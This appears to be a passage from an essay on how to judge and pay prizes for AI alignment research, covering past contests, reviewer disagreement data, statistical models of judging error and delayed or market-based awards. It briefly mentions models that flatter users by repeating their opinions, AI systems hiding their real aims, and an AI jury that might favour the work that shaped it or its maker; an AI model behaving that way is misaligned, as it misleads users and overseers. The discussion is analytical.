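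Both sides had a point, because expertise in a problem and standing in the wider field are different qualifications, and a funder might need some judges with each. Another researcher associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires an entire scientific revolution, and wondered how they would judge more modest proposals. He thought the technical side of making AI systems accept correction was mostly solved, so a panel that included him might have ranked the essays very differently.

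In 2023 AI Alignment Awards announced seven winners from 118 submissions, with prizes between $5,000 and $16,000. The largest was less than a sixth of the advertised maximum, although the organisers had said from the start that most prizes wouldn't exceed $20,000. They published a judge's comment on every winner. Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising, but praised its unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Ruthenis received $11,000, so the judges were paying largely for understanding, as they would have under the first scoring formula.

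Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and a proposed way around them. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that two reasonable-sounding requirements conflict. One requirement is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the AI system should choose the one with the higher expected score. The other is that if an action scores higher both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the system should choose it. A numerical example shows the conflict:

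| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The rule about equal chances makes the system prefer A to B and C to D. The rule about both outcomes makes it prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences are circular, so no system can consistently follow both rules. Soares expected the result to help people analyse other proposals, since each must give up one of the two rules. A losing entrant could check the proof and see why it won, even without agreeing that it was worth $11,000.

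One prize went to a paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. The questions showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. The organisers split the $6,000 among his three colleagues because Perez was an adviser to the contest. Researchers have since used these tests widely, so judges who cared most about influence might well have put this paper first.

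Open Philanthropy, by contrast, kept its judges' names secret. Its AI Worldviews Contest, the successor to the Future Fund's, asked entrants how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely a catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) said that secrecy would stop entrants from tailoring essays to one person's beliefs. It published the range of the judges' estimates so that entrants could see what they were arguing against. The estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

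The judges gave 67% of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and 33% to whether it clarified the concepts involved. Two essays would win $50,000 each, two $37,500 and two $25,000. The contest fixed these sums but not how important an essay had to be to win them, since the two best essays would receive the top prizes regardless of quality. A strong essay could win less because two others were stronger. As in the Future Fund's contest, an essay's worth also depended on what its reader already believed, and these judges began with very different beliefs.

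Most of the six winning essays argued that AGI was further off or less dangerous than many people in the field thought. One inferred from financial markets that investors didn't expect AGI within 30 years, and another put the chance of an AI system hiding its real aims by default below 1%. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) gave no new estimates from the judges, so outsiders can't tell how much the essays changed their views. Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that he could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners.

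At the same time, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on a forecasting tournament, although the report was not a contest entry. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The tournament had ended before the contest opened, so the contest had not prompted the work that Open Philanthropy valued most.

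### A precise standard and a single entry

The contest most like an anchored schedule failed for lack of entrants. In September 2022 the Israeli organisation ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's research programme, which tries to put alignment on a mathematical footing. Researchers had more than a year. ALTER listed eight topics and required either a difficult new theorem or an unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. It also named four past results that would have counted as substantial "at the time", so judges were meant to consider each of these anchors as it looked when it was new, without credit for what it later led to.

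The organiser would choose three finalists, and four judges would each give every finalist up to 4 points. If no finalist reached 12 out of 16, nobody would win. Anyone unsure whether their research qualified could send in a proposal for comment. ALTER received one submission by the deadline, and it didn't merit the prize.

Few people could have won, because the anchors were advanced mathematics from a small research programme and the rules excluded anyone ALTER employed or supported, including some of the people best placed to do the work. One reader was excited by the announcement but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. For a researcher who gave herself a one-in-five chance of winning after a year's work, the prize had an expected value of $10,000. ALTER also wanted to find someone it could hire to continue the research, and a grant to learn the subject might have served that aim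 better.

### Newer prizes

Martian, a company that works on interpretability, has offered the largest prize of this kind so far, $1 million for interpretability research with a focus on AI systems that write code. Martian names four problems: current explanations often fail to generalise, engineers can't use them, they cover only part of what a model does, and the methods don't scale to the largest models. It will judge papers by how much progress they could make on these problems.

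Some of this work would be easy to check. Martian is interested in tests where researchers already know how a model works, perhaps because they built the mechanism into it, and can see whether a method finds that mechanism. It also wants new methods to beat simple alternatives, not just other interpretability methods that may all be weak. But estimating how much progress a paper could make requires a forecast, and the list of problems doesn't give a price for solving any of them.

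The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) relies on the judgement of one person, Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who manages it as a volunteer. Lightcone Infrastructure, which houses the fund, has the final say on payments. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The fund planned to give at least $100,000 in prizes for work done in 2026, with $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Nobody has to apply, as Harms looks for good work himself and invites people to point it out.

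The fund has no tiers, but its rules address some of the problems of earlier contests. Excellent work can win more than once, perhaps in later years, so a later award can correct an early underestimate. Harms has ruled out awards to himself, his family and anyone currently at MIRI. He also told a critic who thought corrigibility research was harmful that a strong argument for that view could win, and that the fund had already set aside some prize money for another critic. Without that assurance, entrants would have good reason to doubt that the Corrigibility Research Fund would pay for such an argument.

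About half of the Corrigibility Research Fund's money goes to grants, which let people start work that prizes may reward later. In the first round, more than 100 people applied for a total of about $2.5 million. The fund made eight awards totaling $132,000 and said that many of the other applicants deserved funding too. Harms was the only judge, but he published his methods separately in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*.

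### What a losing entrant could find out

Scoring systems did little to explain decisions. ALTER kept its scores private, so entrants who fell short wouldn't know by how much. Open Philanthropy gave exact weights to its criteria, but a losing entrant could hardly dispute a judge's statement that the essay hadn't changed her mind. The AI Alignment Prize had almost no criteria, but its organisers emailed criticism to many of the first entrants and published a summary of the most common points. Those entrants probably learned more from the criticism than they would have from a score.

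The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could give the most definite answers because under its rule it could point to the exact counterexample that defeated a proposal. One person posted two rough proposals and asked ARC to explain why they didn't qualify; ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered both. Entrants could send an outline before the deadline and learn whether it was likely to qualify, needed to be clearer or definitely wouldn't win.

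But a counterexample showed entrants only why a proposal fell short of $5,000. Above that, the prize depended mostly on how promising or original ARC found the idea, and a winner of $10,000 had no comparable way to see why someone else had won $20,000. In the specimen schedule, an entrant just below the upper tier would earn $9 million less and would want to know what their insight lacked.

Writing explanations also takes time. One person spending an hour on each of the 197 ELK proposals would need about five weeks. ARC saved much of this work by grouping similar proposals and publishing the counterexamples to each group, which covered about 90% of the submissions. Judges of a fixed-schedule prize could likewise publish shared explanations for common faults, such as repeating earlier work, and write individual ones for claims close to a boundary.

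## How far judges agree on the value of research

A losing entrant can learn from an explanation why one panel rejected her work, but not whether another panel would have done the same. Finding that out requires giving the same work to two panels that don't know each other's verdicts, which the organisers of a large machine learning conference have done twice.

### Two committees for the same papers

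In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of the leading machine learning conference NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed both reviews (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

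By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and new chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the results barely changed. The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%, where committees choosing at random would have disagreed about 35%. Each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. The disagreement falls to 16% if borderline decisions count as agreement, but in 24 cases one committee was unanimous for accepting a paper and the other was unanimous for rejecting it.

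NeurIPS also ranks the papers it accepts, rather like a tiered schedule. Most get a poster, some get a "spotlight" and a few get a full talk. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for the top two ranks and agreed on only three, when random choice would have produced about one. Six papers got a full talk from one committee and a poster from the other.

These reviewers were less reliable when judging the best papers, the kind for which a schedule would pay the most. This is some evidence against Hanson's conjecture that large contributions are easier to judge fairly. The conjecture may still hold for prizes, because the best papers at one conference probably differ in importance by much less than the tenfold gaps in the specimen schedule. The committees also chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience.

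To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence treated each reviewer's score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's leniency and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After correcting for leniency, they found that quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations. They found no relationship among the 414 accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores earned fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A prize panel with the same abilities could keep weak entries out of the lowest tier but still have little idea which entry deserved $10 million.

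Grant reviewers may agree even less. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, following the agency's procedure. Two scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment shows that reviewers couldn't rank good proposals consistently, but it didn't test whether they could tell good proposals from bad ones.

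### Asking how much a work is worth

Judging a prize is harder than reviewing for a conference, because the judge has to say roughly how many times more valuable one work is than another, rather than just sort papers into a few groups. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare 15 works of very different kinds in this way. The researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Each spent an hour or two with an app that showed two works at a time and asked for their relative counterfactual value.

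The range of values differed widely between judges. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, so he valued the top work at about 130,000 times the bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude. If each tier were worth ten times the one below, the same works would span about five tiers by Moorhouse's values and about thirteen by Leech's.

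The researchers also contradicted themselves. Sempere found that one person's answers varied widely when he posed similar comparisons in different ways. In a later exercise about AI risk, researchers used two methods to give ranges instead of single figures, and the ranges from the two methods sometimes did not overlap.

A funder could rescale each judge's answers to cover the same span, as readers of the 2022 exercise suggested. That would help if Leech just uses bigger numbers than Moorhouse, but not if he really thinks the best work is trillions of times better than the worst. Combining the answers was also difficult because some of the average values were negative. The natural way to average ratios is to multiply them and take a root, which doesn't work when a judge gives a work a negative value because they think it did harm.

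Sempere took the variation as a sign that these researchers' views about value were still undeveloped. An hour or two is very little time to judge 15 works. A panel with a written definition of importance and a few anchors would probably do better. The simulated juries of Kahneman and colleagues agreed far more closely, but they were judging misconduct, and most people already have firm opinions about that.

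### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

The most relevant measurement for alignment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement, as a researcher's preferences afterwards matched those of people outside the discussion only 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the revised preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 83% when they also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, but fewer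 than 20 pairs of proposals for the same question met both conditions.

Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs where somebody was confident and saw a large difference, including pairs that answered different questions. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. This estimate doesn't cover cases where nobody is confident, which a prize judge also has to decide.

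The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and ease | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
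| Other | 19% |

A more careful procedure could probably remove the misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, since the researchers had only about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion and four minutes during it. More time might not settle the first two causes, which account for 44% of the disagreements. A funder can address differing weights by defining importance, but a definition won't help judges predict whether an untested technique will work.

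### Letting AI judge

TASTE was designed to test AI models. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers.

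The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which had no partner to discuss the proposals with. Some of their mistakes would still worry a prize funder. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher liked. An AI judge might similarly reward entries for looking like the anchors in a schedule.

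AI systems do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks and measured how well they designed a series of experiments and learned from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human expert with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Judges of conceptual work get no such feedback. The models that Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) tested in *TastyBench* also had none, and they were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations.

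Another difficulty is that many entries will come from AI. Entrants could score hundreds of drafts with the same model that would judge them and submit the highest-scoring one.

Delaney's suggestion that AI might help with judging in a few years is still reasonable, given how fast the models are improving. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For now, a funder could use AI models to search for earlier work and point out passages that a judge has misread, and leave the choice of tier to people.

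### What one judge's error costs

Suppose an insight is worth 32 units, which puts it in the middle of the $1 million tier when distances are measured in powers of ten. Suppose also that judges are right on average and that a judge's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two-thirds of judges will then give estimates within a factor of 3.2 of the truth, between 10 and 100 units. The rest will put the insight in the wrong tier:

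| Judge's estimate | Chance | Payment | Chance × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 units | 15.87% | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| 10 to 100 units | 68.27% | $1 million | $683,000 |
| 100 units or more | 15.87% | $10 million | $1,587,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $2,286,000 |

So a single judge misplaces the insight 32% of the time, and the expected payment is $2.29 million. The judge is as likely to rate the insight too low as too high, but the first error saves the funder $900,000, while the second costs an extra $9 million.

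Averaging several judges' estimates makes large errors much rarer. The funder should average the powers of ten, so that estimates of 10 and 1,000 units give 100, not 505. With five independent judges, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√5, or 0.22, so each boundary is 2.24 standard deviations away instead of one. The panel then puts the insight in the wrong tier 2.5% of the time, and the expected payment falls to $1.10 million.

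However, judges are least likely to misplace an insight whose value is in the middle of a tier. If the value were equally likely to fall anywhere in the tier, on the same scale, one judge would misplace the insight 39% of the time and five would misplace it 18% of the time. An insight worth 80 units should earn $1 million, but five independent judges would put it in the upper tier about a third of the time, so the expected payment would be about $4 million.

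A standard deviation of half an order of magnitude may also be too optimistic, given how far apart Moorhouse and Leech were. If it were a full order of magnitude, one judge would misplace even the insight in the middle of the tier 62% of the time, and five judges would do so 26% of the time.

### When judges make the same mistake

These calculations assume that one judge's error tells us nothing about another's. In practice, judges who trained together or follow the same debates will tend to overrate the same things. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average of *n* judges is

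0.5 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first alone. For the insight worth 32 units, the results are:

| Panel | Correlation | Misplaced | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 32% | $2.29 million |
| Five judges | 0 | 2.5% | $1.10 million |
| Five judges | 0.2 | 10% | $1.39 million |
| Five judges | 0.5 | 20% | $1.80 million |
| Unlimited judges | 0.5 | 16% | $1.64 million |

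Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment judges, but data from the 2014 conference allow a rough guess for machine learning reviewers. If half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects quality and the errors are independent, the average scores of two committees of three should have a correlation of 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. An error correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers on the same committee would explain the gap, and it may have arisen because they had similar backgrounds or read one another's reviews. Other explanations are possible, and the 0.55 figure is uncertain.

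Alignment judges could easily have more in common than that, and critics of the AI Alignment Awards complained that the judges all came from one small community. In the table, replacing five like-minded judges with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts misplacements from 20% to 10%. Adding more like-minded judges instead can't cut them below 16%, however many are added.

### Why the biggest prizes go to overrated work

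An entry can get a very high score because it is very valuable or because the judge overrated it. Very valuable work is rare, so most of the highest scores may go to overrated work, even if judges don't overrate entries on average.

The funder described earlier expected 50 insights a year in the lower tier, 15 in the middle and two in the upper, at a cost of $40 million. If each insight lies in the middle of its tier and a single judge assesses it, the judge will on average recognise 1.7 of the two upper-tier insights, but will also promote about 2.4 from the middle tier. More than half of the $10 million prizes will then go to work that should have earned $1 million or less. The total cost will be about $63 million, which exceeds the funder's budget of $50 million.

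A single judge would award a total of about $17 million to a thousand weak entries, each worth a third of a unit, that should earn nothing. Five independent judges would almost eliminate that cost. They would also reduce the amount paid for the 67 genuine insights to about $42 million, and about nine in ten upper-tier prizes would go to work that deserved them.

A funder can also correct for overrating directly. On a scale of powers of ten, the best guess of an insight's value is

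typical value + *w* × (judges' estimate − typical value),

where *w* is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences in value. Cortes and Lawrence's results suggest a *w* of about a half for one reviewer. If a typical entry is worth 3 units and one judge says 300, the estimate is two powers of ten above the typical value. The best guess is therefore one power of ten above it, or 30 units, which belongs in the middle tier. If five independent judges average 300, *w* rises to 0.83 and the best guess is about 140 units, which belongs in the upper tier.

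The correction makes the best guess of an insight's value depend on the other entries, which is awkward for a fixed schedule. Many poor entries would lower the typical value and could push a good insight into a lower tier. The funder could avoid this by fixing the typical value in advance, which amounts to publishing a higher required score for each tier.

### Reducing the error

More judges are usually worth the money. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for a researcher, hiring four extra judges for a day costs about $4,800 in total. Adding them reduces the expected payment for the insight worth 32 units by nearly $500,000, even if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. One judge could screen the thousands of weak entries, since reviewers seem fairly good at recognising poor work, and the funder could save five-judge panels for entries that might win.

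A new panel should judge any entry considered for the top tier, without knowing that a first panel rated it highly. The funder should rely only on the new panel's estimate, because the first panel's estimate helped to select the entry and is therefore likely to be too high.

Pairwise comparison mainly helps judges who agree about value but use numbers differently. It also exposes contradictions, which a funder can average out. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) addresses how to turn answers like the ones Sempere collected into values. Suppose a judge thinks A is worth ten times B, B is worth ten times C, but A is worth only 20 times C. The best fit to all three answers, on a logarithmic scale, makes A worth about six times B, B about six times C, and A about 34 times C. Each answer is off by a factor of about 1.7, which gives the funder a rough measure of the judge's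 consistency. But the method doesn't produce agreement by itself, since Sempere's researchers disagreed widely while using it.

Finer tiers make errors more common but smaller. If the specimen schedule had twice as many tiers, each paying about 3.2 times as much as the one below, a single judge would assign an insight from the middle of a tier to the wrong tier 62% of the time instead of 32%. Most mistakes would change the payment about threefold instead of tenfold. The expected payment for a $1 million insight would still be close to $2 million.

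A continuous scale has no boundaries, so nobody loses $9 million by falling just short of one, but judges' errors still cause overpayment on average. If payment is proportional to estimated value, an insight that should earn $1 million will earn an average of $1.94 million when one judge values it and $1.14 million when five independent judges do. This happens because, with or without tiers, overestimating the insight's value by a factor of ten adds $9 million to the payment, while underestimating it by the same factor saves only $900,000. A continuous scale treats similar insights similarly, but a funder has to weigh that against the simplicity of a few published sums.

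Hiding entrants' names can reduce favouritism, but reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 didn't know who had written the papers and still disagreed about 23% of them. Names are also hard to hide in a small field, especially when the work is already public. Having judges write down their estimates before seeing each other's is easier and does more to keep their errors independent.

If judges published their reasons, entrants and other researchers could point out misreadings and missing references, which together caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE. This would do less to resolve honest differences over what matters or what will work. Judges who have to defend their scores in public may also undervalue ideas whose promise is hard to explain.

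A funder can test its judging by copying the conference experiments and sending some entries to two panels. It would have to decide in advance what to do when the panels disagree. NeurIPS generally accepted a paper if either committee did, which raised its acceptance rate by only one percentage point. That rule would be too expensive for a prize with tenfold tiers. If two judges separately assessed the insight worth 32 units and the funder paid the higher award, the chance of a $10 million payment would rise from 16% to 29%. The funder should average the two estimates instead.

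## Waiting before judging, and dividing the credit

Five judges can cancel out some of one another's mistakes, but none of them can know how other researchers will later use an idea. If the funder waits to find out, the judges will have more evidence, but a longer wait also makes the prize worth less to someone deciding whether to start the research. Waiting may also show that the result depended on several people's work, so the funder needs a way to divide the money.

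### What a five-year wait changes

The idea in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being worth 500 units and is otherwise worth 5. It earns $1 million if judged at publication, based on its average value. Judges who wait five years pay $10 million if it succeeded and $100,000 if it didn't, an average of $1.09 million.

The average hides what researchers know about their own work. Suppose three of them submit ideas that look equally promising to the judges, but their real chances of a 500-unit result are 2%, 10% and 30%. If they discount late payments at 10% a year and trust the funder to pay, the prize is worth this much to them:

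| Real chance of a 500-unit result | Paid at publication | Paid after five years, in today's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 million | $185,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $677,000 |
| 30% | $1 million | $1.91 million |

Waiting cuts the middle researcher's reward by a third, but it nearly doubles the reward for the researcher with the best idea and gives the one whose idea only looks good much less reason to enter. This sorting depends on researchers judging their own chances sensibly, and overconfident ones will enter anyway.

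Waiting can also help judges estimate counterfactual value. If a rival posts the same idea two months later, the judges can see that the winner was only two months ahead. But more often the rival sees the published version and gives up, and after five years people may not remember how close the rival was. A funder should ask rivals about their progress when the work comes out, even if the judges won't meet for years.

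### How long recognition takes

Some papers wait a long time for citations. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured this delay for 22 million papers published over more than a century. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. For every year in between, they subtracted the actual citations from the line's value and divided the result by the actual citations, or by one if there were none. The paper's score is the sum of these figures. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. One that goes uncited until the tenth year after publication, when it peaks at 20 citations, scores 90.

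The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete scored 2,258, and its citations began rising sharply in 1994. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how substances stick to surfaces had the highest score, 11,600, and its citations began rising sharply in 2002. Most papers scored low, but Ke and colleagues found no gap between ordinary papers and these extreme cases, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

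Citation counts make both papers look more neglected than they were. Chemists used Freundlich's equation for decades without citing him, and physicists were arguing about the Einstein paper long before 1994. A panel of experts in 1960 could have recognised the importance of both.

Recognition often comes from other fields. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. A late panel should therefore include people from fields that have taken up the idea, because alignment researchers alone might miss its importance to those fields.

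Novel papers take longer than average to become highly cited, even when the delay isn't extreme. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed about a million papers published in 2001 for 14 years. It counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. The most novel papers in each field had 40% higher odds of ending up among the top 1% most cited, but in the first three years they were less likely than other papers to be in that group. Their advantage appeared from the fourth year, while moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show one.

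Odds that are 40% higher raise a typical paper's chance of becoming a hit from 1% to about 1.4%, so nearly all novel papers still fail to become hits. The journals a paper cites are also a crude guide to its ideas, since a conceptual advance may cite only the usual journals. Still, a funder that judged everything after two years would probably penalise the unusual work it most wanted.

Early judgements of importance can be wrong in both directions. Connelly and Watts's *Predicting History* describes computer models used to pick out historically important documents from large archives. The models found some of them, but they also labelled too many documents as important and missed many that later proved significant.

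Nobel committees have been waiting longer and longer. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, give the share of prizes that came more than 20 years after the discovery:

| Field | Prizes before 1940 | Prizes after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 49% |

The wait for a Nobel Prize in chemistry has since grown to 30 years, averaged over a decade of prizes, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*.

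Some of these delays were necessary. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s but did not detect it until 2012, and the prize followed a year later. Other delays may just reflect a queue, since each committee can honour at most two discoveries a year. Becattini and colleagues prefer the explanation that major discoveries have become rarer, so committees have to look further back. Either way, 30 years is much longer than judges need to recognise most important work. A fixed schedule avoids a queue by paying everyone who qualifies.

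An alignment funder might reasonably judge a discovery once after about four years and again after about ten. RLHF reached a mass product five years after the paper behind it, and AI research now moves faster than it did then. A delay as long as Freundlich's would be too long for any practical schedule.

### Ten juries for each year's work

A reader of Delaney's essay on AI safety prizes suggested judging the same work repeatedly. The proposed Rolling Hindsight prize covers contributions made in ten successive years, starting in 2027. One year after each of those years, a jury awards $10 million to whoever did most that year to make things go well, or splits the money among several projects. A new jury does the same for that year's work after two years, then three, and so on up to ten.

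Ten contribution years with ten juries each make 100 awards, or $1 billion. The payments rise and then fall as the juries overlap:

| Year of the scheme | Juries sitting | Paid that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $10 million |
| 6 | 5 | $50 million |
| 11 | 10 | $100 million |
| 16 | 5 | $50 million |
| 20 | 1 | $10 million |

In year 11, the work of year 1 gets its tenth and last jury and the work of year 10 gets its first.

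To somebody who discounts at 10% a year, the $100 million for each contribution year is worth about $61 million when the work is done. A single award of $100 million after five years would be worth almost the same, $62 million. The rolling version does change who gets the money. A result that looks brilliant for two years and then fails to hold up could win $20 million at most, while one that nobody notices until the fifth year could still win $60 million.

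The reader who proposed the scheme thought it depended entirely on choosing the juries and getting them to explain what they would count as making things go well. Well-known jurors with public writings might give researchers enough guidance.

Rolling Hindsight has its juries compare contributions with one another, so the best work of a dull year would earn as much as the best work of a great one. This means it is not a fixed-schedule prize, but a funder could combine the two ideas by having each jury choose a tier and pay a tenth of that tier's sum. If four juries put an insight in the lower tier of the specimen schedule and six put it in the middle tier, it would earn $640,000. One harsh jury would reduce the researcher's prize by much less than it does now.

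Paying in tenths makes income steadier, but judges' errors would still raise the average payment. Topping up the prize whenever a later jury chose a higher tier, but never reducing it, would raise the average further.

Ten juries are probably more than necessary. Three juries, meeting after one, four and ten years, would still allow time for the value of novel work to become clear, with less than a third of the judging.

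Another of Delaney's readers wanted a yearly "Nobel prize for AI safety". A trusted panel would honour the best technical work, policy work and community building, and prestige would matter more than money. New prizes can earn that prestige fairly quickly. *The "Missing Nobels"*, by Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that half began after 1980 and a third after 2000. But only three of the 99 were for early-career researchers, who usually need money most.

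### Future AI judges and payment on use

One respondent to the Rolling Hindsight proposal favoured waiting even longer, until superintelligent AI systems could decide who had contributed most to a good outcome. A promise of rewards at that point gives researchers little guidance on what to work on. But if the rewards were large enough, it might still persuade some people to do research instead of spending the crucial years getting rich.

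An AI jury could read every draft, message and program behind every claim, whereas a human panel might have a day for each claim. Today's models are poor judges of research proposals, so a funder relying on this plan is betting that they will improve. Researchers also have to trust a judge that doesn't exist yet, so many will discount the prize heavily.

Alignment research is particularly hard for an AI jury to judge fairly, because the jury's own aims are among the things the research was meant to get right. A system might favour the work that shaped it or the company that built it. The funder could use systems from several companies and write down now what it counts as important, so that they apply its standard instead of their own. Testing the systems on old research would help less than it seems, since their training data may show which papers became famous.

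Under the 2024 proposal to pay for ideas that AI companies adopt, the companies would jointly put up at least $10 million. They would pay for a safety technique once they had used it in an AGI or near-AGI product for at least three months without an apparent safety problem. An idea that had earned a smaller award could earn another if it was later used in AGI.

Under this plan, the company that owes the money also reports whether it used the idea. Outsiders can't check how a closed model works, so the proposal relies on the prize being too small to be worth lying about. An independent funder would remove most of the temptation to lie.

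Three months is also too short. A technique with a hidden flaw that causes a visible failure about once every two years has an 88% chance of showing no failure in three months. The funder could pay part of the prize at adoption and the rest several years later.

### Judging a few papers and pricing the rest

In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes evaluating a small random sample of papers after, say, 30 years. Several groups of historians, unaware of one another, would rank each chosen paper against others from its time, and the median of their rankings would become its official rank. Until then, people could trade claims whose value depends on that rank.

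Suppose a claim on a paper pays $1 for each percentile, so it pays $80 if the paper is ranked above 80% of its contemporaries. Anyone who expects that rank will buy the claim at $60. If the paper isn't drawn for review, all trades are cancelled and refunded. The price therefore estimates the rank historians would give the paper if they reviewed it, and universities and journals could use that estimate without waiting 30 years.

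Compound interest makes careful evaluation affordable. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines that authors who feel neglected each pay $10 towards a possible evaluation a century later. At 3% a year after inflation, each $10 grows to about $190. If historians evaluate one paper in a hundred, they can spend about $19,000 on each evaluation.

The plan is open to manipulation if the price decides a prize. A researcher could buy 10,000 claims on her own paper at $20 more than they are worth, to push the price into a higher tier. She would lose $200,000 if the historians evaluated the paper. With a 1% chance of evaluation, her expected loss is only $2,000, while moving from the lower tier to the middle one earns her $900,000. The expected gain for traders who bet against her would be just as small, and their money would be tied up for decades. A funder who used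 prices to award prizes would have to evaluate many more papers, especially those priced just above a tier boundary.

It could instead drop the market, judge only one claim in ten, chosen at random, and pay ten times the usual sum. This would cut the judging by nine-tenths and leave the average payment unchanged. But a researcher with a million-dollar insight would have a 90% chance of getting nothing, and few could afford that risk.

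In a quicker variant, respected alignment researchers would judge a random sample of proposals each round while traders predicted their verdicts on the rest. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that a public market would add much information, and suggested that grant-makers could practise forecasting on finished research, which would give them much faster feedback.

### Investors who buy the claim

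Late prizes don't cover researchers' expenses while they wait. In an impact market, a researcher can sell some or all of the right to a future prize to an investor who pays now. The investor receives that share of the prize if the work wins, and can resell the right before then.

The project considered earlier cost $80,000 and had an expected prize of $170,000 after five years, with an 80% chance that the funder would pay. An investor who bought the whole claim for $80,000 could expect to receive $136,000, a return of about 11% a year. The sale would cover the researcher's costs, and she would bear none of the risk.

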